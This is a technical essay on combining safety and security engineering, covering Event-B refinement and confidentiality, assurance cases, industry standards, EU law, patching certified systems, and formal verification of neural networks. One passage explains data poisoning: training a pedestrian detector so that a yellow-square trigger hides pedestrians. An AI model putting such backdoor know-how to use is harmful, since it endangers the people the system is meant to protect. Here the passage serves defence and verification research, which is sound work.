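Integrity, meaning that nobody has altered data or equipment without permission, suits this method well. The integrity requirement "a fresh reading equals the true charge" is an invariant, so once the engineer has proved it, every correct refinement keeps it.

Availability is harder to handle, because a system that does nothing violates no invariant about intruders. In Tokeneer, a door that never opens is a correct refinement of the first model, because refinement allows stricter guards, including one that never holds. A detailed event can't happen in any situation where the abstract event can't, so the proof that intruders stay out still holds after refinement. But engineers have to check again at every level that authorised people can get in.

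Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues check that the design allows events mainly by replaying scenarios, such as two authorised users entering one after the other. This tests only the chosen scenarios, although a model checker can also search for states in which the system is stuck. The team distinguishes between showing that the design does not *prevent* an event and showing that the event will eventually happen, and SHARCS covers only the former. For a hospital ward behind a secure door, how quickly the door opens would also matter a great deal.

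Engineers can turn some deadlines into invariants by adding a clock. For example, if *wait* is the number of seconds since an authorised person presented a card, the invariant could be that *wait* ≤ 5 until the door opens. The event that advances the clock then breaks the invariant unless the door opens in time. A guard on this event could preserve the invariant, but it would make the model unrealistic, because time doesn't stop while a lock is jammed. The engineer has to prove that the lock always responds soon enough. That proof also needs assumptions about the attacker, because no design can meet a deadline over a network that an attacker can block indefinitely.

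### Why refinement can leak a secret

Refinement can break confidentiality even when it preserves every invariant. Suppose a device holds a secret bit, *h*, and outputs a bit, *b*, that anyone can read. The abstract event has the guard *b* ∈ {0, 1}, so the device may output either bit. A programmer refines this guard to *b* = *h*, so the device outputs the secret bit. Because *h* is 0 or 1, the new guard implies the old one, so the refinement proof succeeds and every invariant of the abstract model still holds despite the leak.

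| Rule | Possible outputs when *h* = 0 | Possible outputs when *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output any bit | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Output the secret bit | 0 | 1 |
| Always output 0 | 0 | 0 |

An observer learns nothing when the two columns are the same, as in the first and last rows. The last row is also a correct refinement of the first, and it is harmless. Both this rule and the leaking one satisfy the refinement obligation.

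No single run of the device would reveal the leak. If *h* is 1 and the device outputs 1, it may have picked that bit without using *h*. Finding the leak requires comparing two runs with different secrets and checking whether an observer could tell them apart. An invariant, however, concerns one state of one run. Refinement removes possible runs, which is harmless if each run must satisfy the requirement separately. But confidentiality requires every run with one secret to have a matching run with another secret, and refinement may remove the matching run.

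One remedy is to have the abstract model fully determine what outsiders can see. If it requires the device to output 0, or some function of public data, a refinement cannot choose a different value. A refinement could still leak the secret by blocking the output in some cases, for instance by adding the guard *h* = 0. An observer who saw no output would then learn that *h* is 1, so the engineer must also prove that refinement doesn't block the output.

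That rule is too strict for devices that need random numbers, as most encryption does. Under a less restrictive approach, refinement may settle choices the designer has left open, such as which of two equivalent message formats to use, but not choices that must stay unpredictable while the device is running. An equivalent way to express that restriction is to track which secrets remain possible after each output. With "output any bit", an observer who sees 1 can't rule out either value of *h*, but with "output the secret bit", only *h* = 1 remains possible, so a stricter refinement rule would reject the second as a refinement of the first.

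Engineers can also recheck confidentiality on the final model by combining two copies of the system into one larger model. Both copies receive the same public inputs but hold different secrets, and the invariant is that their public outputs agree. The proof fails for the leaking device because one copy outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. Existing tools can handle this check because the comparison of two runs is now an ordinary invariant of a single model. The larger model has the square of the original number of states, so a million states become a trillion. When the copies make random choices, engineers also have to decide how to match the choices in one copy with those in the other.

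A correct comparison of possible outputs can still miss a leak, because it ignores probability. Suppose the device outputs the secret bit nine times out of ten and the opposite bit otherwise. Both outputs are possible for either secret, so the columns of the table agree. Yet an observer who sees three independent outputs and guesses the majority value will be right about 97% of the time. Ordinary Event-B does not model probabilities, so the engineer needs another method to find such a leak.

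Safety and confidentiality can also conflict directly. A safe charger stops when the battery is full, so anyone who can measure the current in the cable can find out whether it is full. Encrypting the readings does not prevent this, because the safety requirement makes the current depend on the charge. The designer can keep the exact percentage secret while accepting that outsiders may learn when charging ends, but has to write that exception into the confidentiality requirement.

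### Assumptions about physics and the attacker

Event-B models change in steps, whereas a battery charges continuously, so Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues assume that the system divides continuous quantities into discrete values. The toy charger contains the same assumption, since it never adds more than one per cent between readings. If a more powerful charger adds up to three per cent in that time, a correct reading of 99 can lead to a charge of 102. Stopping at any reading above 97 keeps the charge within 100 per cent, but the engineer has to know the maximum charging rate from physics and measurements on the equipment.

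Mistakes can also happen when people translate the design into a model. In SHARCS, the diagrams have no formal meaning, and people write the Event-B model from them by hand. Someone then has to turn the finished model into software. Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues cite Rivera and others, who modelled Tokeneer in Event-B and used a plug-in to generate Java code from the model. Generating the code reduces the risk of copying errors, but the result then depends on the plug-in being correct.

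The attacker's powers are the hardest assumption to justify. Researchers often analyse communication protocols by assuming a Dolev-Yao attacker, who can read, block, alter, replay and send any message on the network but cannot break the encryption. This is a demanding test for the messages in a charging system, but it leaves out someone who opens the battery, takes out the chip and reads the key, or a garage that loads altered software into the battery. That software would send false readings with valid codes and rising numbers, which none of the four attack events covers.

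A proof must limit what the attacker can do, because an attacker who can change any variable can break any invariant. The limit should be realistic for the equipment. Before the Jeep recall, a modeller could have proved the car safe by assuming that no outsider can send commands to the radio, but the open port made that assumption false. The attackers at the Saudi refinery rewrote the safety controllers' program in memory. In Event-B terms, they changed the guards of the controllers' own events, which most models treat as fixed. To represent this, an engineer would add an event after which the controller may do anything, then check whether any part of the design that the attacker has not reached, such as a mechanical relief valve, still preserves the invariant.

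## Should safety and security be certified together or separately?

A proof like the one for the battery charger depends on assumptions, such as that no attacker has the key. Before a manufacturer can sell a critical system, an authority or an independent assessor usually has to accept those assumptions along with the other evidence. Manufacturers often present the evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. A *safety case* is an assurance case about safety. Military, offshore oil, railway and nuclear projects all need one, according to *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013). Engineers disagree about whether the security argument belongs in the safety case, and whether the same people should write both.

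### One process for both

Supporters of a unified process want one risk assessment, one set of requirements and one test plan. In *Towards Effective Safety and Cybersecurity Co-engineering in Critical Domains*, Babeshko, Illiashenko and Di Giandomenico (2023) expect this to reduce duplicated work, expose dependencies and give regulators a single account to examine.

Bearfield, van Gulijk and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transformation of Cyber Security/Safety Assurance* that safety and security standards constrain the layout of a train's equipment in different ways. To meet a safety target of less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, designers might build three independent channels for a function and act on whatever two of them agree on. The railway security specification TS 50701 instead groups equipment into *zones*, which communicate only through controlled *conduits*.

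An engineer could follow both rules and put all three channels in one zone behind one gateway. Suppose each channel gives a wrong output with probability 0.001. If the channels are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is about 0.000003. But an intruder who takes over the gateway could send all three channels the same false data. If the probability of that is 0.0001, it is more than 30 times as likely as two or more channels independently being wrong. Three gateways would restore some independence but add equipment to protect. Bearfield and colleagues know of no proven good practice for meeting both sets of requirements, and they want engineers to settle the layout jointly at the start.

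They also mention the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. A US investigation found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of the whole flight-control function behind the crashes. The crashes involved no attacker, but dividing the evidence between safety and security specialists could create a similar gap.

One argument against certifying them together is that few people are expert in both fields. The two cultures also treat information differently. Safety engineers share accident reports so that others can learn from them, while security engineers keep vulnerabilities secret until they are fixed. A unified process would therefore need rules about who may read which part of the file. The expected savings in effort and cost are also unconfirmed in practice, as Babeshko and colleagues acknowledge, although they favour integration.

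### Separate teams that exchange information

*Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, proposes *independent co-assurance*. The safety and security teams keep their own methods and experts, but agree in advance on synchronisation points where they exchange specified information.

The teams begin by agreeing on goals, synchronisation points and a dictionary. The dictionary can define "risk" in two ways, provided everyone understands how the definitions relate. Each team then models its own process and argument, and together they link related items. For the braking car, they might link the hazard "the car slows sharply on a clear road" to the attack "an intruder forges a radar reading". If either entry changes, the link shows who needs to know. Johnson found that many methods assume a one-off analysis and give no advice on updating it, which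 is a serious omission because new vulnerabilities keep appearing.

The arrangement depends on each team knowing what the other needs. In the braking car, checking an authentication code takes a hundredth of a second, and the safety team has to widen the braking margin to allow for it, but a security engineer may never mention the delay. Johnson acknowledges that such interactions are hard to identify and that the teams' schedules tend to diverge. Her case studies only partly evaluate the framework, and she concludes that it has "some utility".

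### A safety case that answers for attacks

Bloomfield and colleagues focus more on what the safety case contains than on who does the work. They argue that a system that is not secure is not safe, so a safety case has to show that its claims still hold under attack. The hazards stay the same, but the likelihood that they lead to an accident may change. In their method, *security-informed safety*, analysts go through an existing safety case and examine how an attacker affects each claim. They demonstrate it on an outline case for a device such as a medical infusion pump.

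The same method works for the claim "the brake computer receives a correct reading of the gap in time to stop". The left column lists the supporting points an ordinary safety case might include.

| Claim in the safety case | Claim added for attacks | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The computer rejects readings that noise has corrupted | It also rejects forged and replayed readings | A proof of the message checks, and penetration testers' attempts to get past them |
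| The garage sets up the radar correctly | Nobody else can change its settings or keys | Access records, and a check by a second person |
| Each car's radar is equivalent to the one the assessor tested | Nobody altered its software on the way from the supplier | A digital signature that the radar checks whenever it starts |
| The programming tools introduce no errors | Nobody has made the tools insert code or hide findings | A repeat of the build and tests with independent tools |
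| The car copes with faults that develop in service | The manufacturer notices new attacks and can repair the software for as long as people drive the car | Monitoring reports, timed update drills and regular reviews of the encryption |

The last row is the hardest to support because a security measure can weaken even when nobody touches the car. Attackers acquire better tools, so a code that resisted them in the first year may not do so in the fifteenth. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this may greatly affect how long operators can plan to keep equipment in service.

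They also add two claims near the top of the case. The first is that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems. In the car, for example, an intruder might use the radar's connection to reach the steering. The second concerns confidentiality, since a stolen design document can help someone prepare an attack.

Bloomfield and colleagues support claims by matching them to entries in a US government catalogue of security measures, such as giving each user only the access they need. A match shows that the designers chose a recognised measure, but somebody still has to test whether it works. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect it to be difficult to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual standard in British safety law. This standard requires weighing the cost of a further measure against the risk it removes, but nobody knows the risk of attacks.

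In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (2023), Bandur, Lawford and colleagues arrived at a similar method after trying a unified one. Their group at McMaster University had treated safety and security as equals in an assurance case for over-the-air car updates. The case helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for secure updates. They later doubted the equal treatment because an attacker can bypass the barriers that a safety argument relies on.

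They now complete the safety case first and then mark every claim that a malicious act could invalidate. Their example is a fast-food coffee cup, which contains no software. The original case assumed that toxic substances could get into a cup only if somebody stored the cup in the wrong place. To guard against deliberate poisoning, they added restricted access, staff vetting and protection against tampering.

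They mainly advise rewriting the existing claims instead of adding security claims beside them, because adding claims duplicates work and hides interactions. For the car, the first row of the table could become a single claim: "the computer acts only on readings that the radar sent within the last tenth of a second and that neither noise nor a person has altered". The time limit now covers the forgery check too, so a reviewer can see that a slow check would break the claim.

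Bandur and colleagues say that their method is not a full security analysis, and they have not yet compared it with treating safety and security as equals. For example, a thief who copies data about the driver's journeys does not undermine any safety claim, so the manufacturer still needs a separate security assessment. The method fits well with Johnson's separate teams, who can use the marked claims to decide what to discuss. That combination seems easier to justify than a full merger, which would require both professions to reorganise for savings that nobody has measured.

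### How the standards divide the work

Most standards treat safety and security separately but require or recommend some exchange between them. For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. A brake computer that responds correctly to a forged reading is not malfunctioning, so the forgery falls under the security standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Both standards require the company to keep up communication between the two disciplines. The safety team gives the security team a list of hazards and their severity, and the security team reports which attacks could cause them.

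Babeshko and colleagues find that ISO/SAE 21434 specifies what companies must do but gives limited guidance on how to do it. They suggest an exchange between safety and security in every phase, from the first hazard report to a joint plan for handling incidents after sale. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and that of ISO/SAE 21434 from 2021. ISO is revising ISO 26262, the safety standard, and its entry for Part 8 lists a 12-week ballot on the draft from 14 October 2026.

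In industrial plants, IEC 61508 covers safety and IEC 62443 covers security, though IEC 61508 also requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions. IEC's technical report TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), explains how to apply the two standards together. It treats the safety and security assessments as parts of a higher-level risk assessment and includes a trade-off analysis for conflicts. The security team has to tell the safety team which countermeasures it plans, so that both teams can check the effects of those countermeasures.

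The report also defines a "security environment", an area in which all relevant countermeasures are in place and effective. This lets safety engineers analyse equipment inside the area without considering every possible attack. But the refinery attackers of 2017 were already inside such an area, so a safety case that relies on the definition needs evidence that the countermeasures work. The report is still in its first edition, and IEC (2019) gives 2026 as its stability date, when the committee decides whether to confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it.

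Aviation ties security most directly to safety. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024) describes a European rule from 2020, CS-25.1319, that requires makers of large aircraft and their suppliers to assess and reduce security risks. In *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts three industry documents as a way to comply: ED-202A for the process, ED-203A for the methods and ED-204 for keeping aircraft secure in service.

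The security team identifies what needs protection and how an attacker could reach it. The safety assessment establishes how an attack would affect the aircraft. The teams assess the risk from that effect and the difficulty of the attack, then add protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. The threshold depends on the aircraft, so a threat with a "major" safety effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. After delivery, operators report security events to the designer, who must also assess unforeseen threats.

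EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, has replaced ED-202A with ED-202B, *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), although EASA's guidance still cited ED-202A in August 2026. ED-203A remains in use. Papageorgiou (2026) announced in July, in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, that EUROCAE had published answers to industry questions about using ED-203A with ED-202B.

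### Patching a certified system

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the software that checks messages to the brake computer. The security team wants to send out a fix within days, because attackers can read about the flaw too. But the safety assessor approved a particular version of the software, and any change could introduce a new mistake. Reassessment can be slow and expensive. Dantas and colleagues quote the coordinator of a US defence research project, who said that changing one line of aircraft software can cost millions of dollars.

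A small change can be dangerous. Suppose the fix uses a stronger authentication code, which takes 0.03 seconds to check instead of 0.01. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 40 centimetres further before it brakes. If the computer still triggers braking 27.2 metres from the obstacle, the car may have only 24.6 metres left for a stop that takes 25, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 km/h. The patch left the braking rule unchanged but broke its assumption about the delay before braking.

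Waiting is also dangerous, so manufacturers need temporary measures. They might block the attacker's route at the gateway or switch off the flawed remote service. They could also switch off automatic braking, but drivers would then lose its protection. The security team knows how likely an attack is becoming, and the safety team knows how many collisions automatic braking prevents, so neither can make this decision alone.

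Engineers can also reduce re-assessment work through a *change impact analysis*, in which they trace which claims depend on the changed part and review only those. The logical arguments that Dantas and colleagues propose would let software do part of the tracing. ED-202B improves the guidance on this analysis and adds a questionnaire. According to an earlier notice from EUROCAE (2024), one reason for the revision is that a change can bring a security threat to a product certified before it had any security specification.

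The analysis is easier if the original case leaves room for change. If the assessor had approved braking at 27.4 metres for any check that takes up to two hundredths of a second, a patch within that limit would need a timing measurement and tests of the new code. Only a slower patch, such as the three-hundredths one, would also need a new argument about stopping distance.

### Designs that make patching easier

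A designer can separate the parts that change often from those that must stay stable. In the car, a gateway between the radio and the brake network could hold the message filters. The manufacturer could then update the filters every month without changing the brake software. The assessor would need to know only that the gateway never delays a message beyond an agreed limit and that the car stays safe if the gateway fails.

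Both functions can also run on one processor if its operating system gives each program its own memory and a fixed share of processing time. The assessor examines this separation carefully once. After that, a change to the security program should not disturb the braking program, unless the operating system has a flaw.

When messages cross a network, the sending and receiving devices can do all the checking. Engineers call the network between them a *black channel* because the safety argument treats it as unknown. Technicians can therefore patch its routers and switches without revisiting that argument. However, in many such designs the checks detect only accidental errors. Protection against forgery requires authentication in the devices at each end, and their software may then need patches too.

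Some protective devices can work independently of any software, like the cut-off switch in the charger or a relief valve at a refinery. They need no security patches, and they limit the harm while engineers repair the rest of the system.

Redundant channels are of limited help when they all share a security flaw. Suppose a railway system has three such channels, and the operator patches them one at a time. With one channel patched, an attacker can still control the other two and outvote it. With two patched, a mistake in the patch can make both give the same wrong output and outvote the third. To avoid both dangers, the operator would need different patches from different teams, but Bearfield and colleagues doubt that separate teams produce truly independent designs even when there is no hurry.

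### What EU law requires

Besides the EU AI Act, two EU regulations affect this work directly. Under the adopted text, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its essential requirements state that control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could lead to a hazardous situation, as far as the circumstances and risks warrant. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in them. The regulation therefore makes attacks part of the safety assessment. One technical guide is the IEC specification *Safety of machinery* (2023), which has a chapter on protection against corruption.

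The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts that connect to a device or network. Under its adopted text, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

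The Act also requires them to deliver security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. This shortens the change impact analysis, because the assessor does not have to examine new features at the same time. The analysis is still needed, as the slower authentication check shows.

A factory robot can fall under both regulations. Its maker must supply security fixes without delay and keep the robot safe after each one, so a six-month approval process for every change would be hard to sustain. Cars and certified aircraft are largely outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they have their own approval rules. For cars, UN regulations cover cyber security management and software updates.

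### What companies do

Evidence about everyday practice is scarce. Johnson cites research by Elahi and colleagues, who found that organisations try to consider security early but often build it in much later. By then, the safety requirements may have fixed much of the design. Bearfield and colleagues add that train makers increasingly assemble other companies' systems, so they have less control over the software they must vouch for.

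Most of the published trials come from researchers and consultants. The University of York's *1.4 Impact of security on safety* describes one in which a team added malicious acts to the possible causes in an ordinary hazard study of a self-driving test vehicle. It says falsified data could make the vehicle hit obstacles that its laser sensor had detected, or trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. The trial shows that safety engineers can extend a method they already use, but not how much this costs in a commercial project.

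The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) also offers a set of guides to the approach, *Security informed safety*. *Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS* (Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu, 2025) presents software that identifies attacks on safety and generates fragments of an assurance case. Neither shows how many companies have changed their process. A fair comparison would follow similar products through unified and separate processes, and record the hours worked, the conflicts found before sale and the time needed to approve each patch. Babeshko and colleagues report that companies do not even have practical guidelines for measuring the efficiency of their present methods.

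## Can the same proofs be applied to a trained neural network?

The proofs described so far all start from a written statement of what a part must do, and a learned component has no such statement. Tools can prove some properties of trained networks, but these are much narrower than "the network detects pedestrians".

### The missing specification

Refinement would start with a requirement on the whole car, which is easy to state. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) write this requirement for an automated emergency brake as EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*, where *S* is a set of safe states. The formula means that emergency braking from any state in *S* leaves the car in *S*. An engineer can refine this into requirements on the brakes, the computer and the stopping distance, but cannot do the same for the camera.

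The next requirement down might be "if a pedestrian is less than 27 metres ahead, the network reports one". To continue the refinement, the engineer would have to express this in the variables of the detailed model, which are the brightness values of the pixels, perhaps three million numbers per image. "Pedestrian" would have to become a condition on these numbers that holds for a child under an umbrella and a man half hidden by a van, but not for a footballer on a poster. Anyone who could write that condition could program it directly. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues more generally that if people could formalise what correctness means, they would probably not need the network.

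*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar of specialists in safety and machine learning. The participants called relating the meaning of a requirement to pixels an open challenge, and thought it unlikely that formal modelling of neural networks would become feasible. This gap also affects certification because, as Rueß and Burton point out, current rules expect a correct and complete specification before a system goes into operation.

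In practice, the training data serve as the specification. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) quotes the slogan "data is the new specification". But a million labelled images give the right answer only for those images, whereas a proof obligation in Event-B covers every value of the variables.

One way to write a formal specification for a trained network is to define its inputs with a second network. Engineers train a generative network, which produces images from a few input numbers, and then require the first network to give the right answer for every image the second can produce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this method for changes that occur in the real world, and notes that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generative network. For example,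 the proof doesn't cover fog if the generative network can't produce foggy images.

The more common approach is to look for a property that doesn't mention pedestrians at all.

### Dirt, stickers and poisoned data

Green's speck of dust and a sticker on the sign can cause the same misreading, because both change some pixel values and the network's arithmetic does not depend on who changed them or why.

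Requiring that small changes to an image not change the network's answer can therefore serve both safety and security. This is mutual reinforcement, as with the authentication code that also detects errors caused by noise.

However, an attacker can search for inputs that cause failures, whereas accidents produce them only by chance. Suppose one smudge in a million leads to a misreading. A car that collects a new smudge every day would probably go for centuries without a misreading. An attacker who has a copy of the network and tries 1,000 simulated smudges a second would get through a million in about 17 minutes, and better search methods need far fewer attempts. Testing with random dirt is therefore reasonable evidence of safety against accidents but poor evidence of security against attackers. A proof that covers every smudge of a given kind holds whether the smudge is accidental or deliberate.

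*Data poisoning* is an attack during development in which the attacker adds altered examples to the training data, such as images of pedestrians with a small yellow square in the corner and the label "empty road". The trained network may detect pedestrians normally until someone wears a yellow square. This hidden trigger is called a backdoor. If the training data serve as the specification, the attacker has changed the specification, and a network that fits the data perfectly will also have learned the backdoor.

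Training data can also be corrupted by accident. Careless workers might label wheelchair users as luggage, and the network would learn that as readily as it learns poisoned labels. Checking where the data came from and who could alter them is a security measure that the car's safety depends on. Having a second person check a sample of the labels helps catch mistakes, but if an attacker poisons only a few hundred images in a million, the sample may well miss them.

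### Local robustness

The usual formal version of "small changes must not change the answer" is *local robustness*. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines it for an image *x*₀ that belongs to class *c*. The network must assign class *c* to every input *x* with

‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε

The left side is the distance between the two images, and ε is the radius of the neighbourhood. Researchers often measure the distance by the largest change to any pixel value, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once.

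Cameras usually record brightness in 256 steps, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 1/255 then allows each value to move by one step, which nobody would see. The neighbourhood still contains far too many images to test. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits.

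The definition avoids the specification problem by treating the label of *x*₀ as the correct answer for its neighbours, so a person has to label only one image. The distance has to suit the threat. Dirt and stickers change a few pixels a lot, whereas a radius of 1/255 allows tiny changes everywhere. For a sticker, the engineer might instead allow any values inside a patch of 20 by 20 pixels and keep the rest of the image fixed. A successful proof would then also rule out a yellow-square backdoor at that place in that image, but the engineer would have to repeat the proof for other places and other images.

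### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs and one output:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

ReLU, the most common non-linear step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the network reports an obstacle if *y* ≥ 0 and a clear road otherwise. At *x*₀ = (0.5, 0.2), the first ReLU gives 0.3 and the second gives 0, so *y* is 0.3 and the network reports an obstacle. We want to know whether it does so for every input within a given radius of *x*₀.

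*Interval bounds* are the simplest method. The engineer starts with the range of each input and works out the range of each later quantity, taking the worst case at every step.

| Quantity | Range at radius 0.1 | Range at radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| *x*₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.9 to 0.3 |
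| First ReLU | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.9 |
| Second ReLU | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |
| *y* | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.9 |

At radius 0.1, *y* is always positive, so the network is robust. At radius 0.3, the lower bound on *y* is −0.3, so the result is inconclusive. For *y* to reach −0.3, the first ReLU would have to be 0 while the second is 0.3. But the second is 0.3 only when *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.5, and those inputs make the first 0.3 as well. The interval bounds miss this connection because they are computed as if each ReLU had its own *x*₁.

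An exact search keeps the connection. Each ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it gives zero. Once the engineer fixes which are on, *y* is a simple linear formula, and a constraint solver can look for an input in the neighbourhood that makes it negative. Two ReLUs give four cases at radius 0.3:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Formula for *y* | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
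| on | on | 1 − 2*x*₂ | 0 |
| on | off | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0 |
| off | on | 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

No case gives a negative *y*, so the network reports an obstacle everywhere within radius 0.3. At radius 0.4, *x*₂ can reach 0.6 and the first formula falls to −0.2. The solver would return a *counterexample*, an input such as (0.9, 0.6) where the network reports a clear road. Anyone can check it by running the network once.

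Exact search is difficult because there are so many cases. Three hundred ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out many of them together, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the worst-case difficulty still depends on the number of non-linear steps. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that tools often compute only bounds to save time, even when an exact answer is possible.

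*Branch and bound* combines the two. The tool calculates bounds, and if they don't settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and calculates bounds for each. At radius 0.3, splitting on the second ReLU is enough:

- If it is off, *y* equals the first ReLU, which is never negative.
- If it is on, *y* is the first ReLU minus (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). A ReLU is never smaller than its input, so *y* is at least (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), or 1 − 2*x*₂. Since *x*₂ is at most 0.5, this is at least 0.

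The second case works because *x*₁ stays in the formula until it cancels. Modern tools do the same with *linear bounds*, which enclose each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, the second ReLU receives a number *z* between −0.9 and 0.3, and its output is at most 0.25*z* + 0.225. The first ReLU's output is at least a quarter of its input. Together these bounds give *y* ≥ 0.025 − 0.5*x*₂, so *y* is at least −0.225. That improves on −0.3 without any splitting, but it isn't enough for a proof. The best tools adjust the slopes of the lines automatically and split only when necessary.

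A tool can also split an input's range in half instead of splitting on a ReLU. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs but badly for images with thousands. If the tool used only intervals, it would also fail on this small example, because *y* is exactly zero when *x*₂ is 0.5 and *x*₁ is above 0.5, and the interval lower bound for any box at that edge is slightly negative, however small the box.

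### ACAS Xu, a network with real requirements

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, gave researchers a set of neural networks with written requirements, which is rare. The inputs to each network are five numbers that describe the encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft, rather than pixels. The network calculates a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Engineers can write conditions on such numbers. For example, if an intruder is straight ahead and closing in, the network must not advise that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

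In 2017, Katz and colleagues published ten properties of this kind. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In that competition, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, often in only a few seconds.

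With a real specification, the tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, about a quarter. Each counterexample gives the engineers a specific encounter to examine, which testing might never have found. It doesn't necessarily mean a collision, because that also depends on what both aircraft do next and on later advice.

ACAS Xu is a favourable case because its inputs are few and have a physical meaning, so the engineers could write the requirements in terms of those inputs. The competition includes another example from aviation, a set of networks supplied by Collins Aerospace that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the questions are about robustness, and others are about whether the prediction moves in the right direction as the readings shift or stays in an expected range for given readings. The winning tool settled all 62 questions,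 with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, compares them on the same questions and on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year. In 2026, 13 tools competed, and the main track had 3,373 questions in 24 groups. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

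The overall share hides large differences between groups. These are the winner's results on six of them:

| Task | Parameters per network | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, advice to aircraft | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, image recognition | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, image recognition | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
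| Tiny ImageNet, image recognition | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, image recognition | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool answered every question about the largest network but failed on more than a third of those about the small transformers, a type of network whose non-linear steps are more complicated than a ReLU. Difficulty also depends heavily on how large a change the question allows. For VGG16, the questions range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

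The traffic-sign row is the most worrying one for a car maker. The networks use weights of +1 and −1 to save computing power, and some of the questions allow changes of up to 15 brightness steps. No tool produced a proof for any of these questions. The 36 counterexamples show that someone can change the network's answer in most of these cases, but doing so requires control over every pixel, which a sticker does not give.

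The shares also reflect how people chose the questions. For CIFAR-100, the researchers who proposed the group removed images that a simple method could already verify, and kept only some of those with counterexamples. Konstantin Kaulen's results are a better guide to ordinary performance. He trained networks to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on each with 10,000 test images of ten kinds of things, such as cats and lorries, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

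| Network and radius | Correct answers | Correct and proved robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider network, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard network, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

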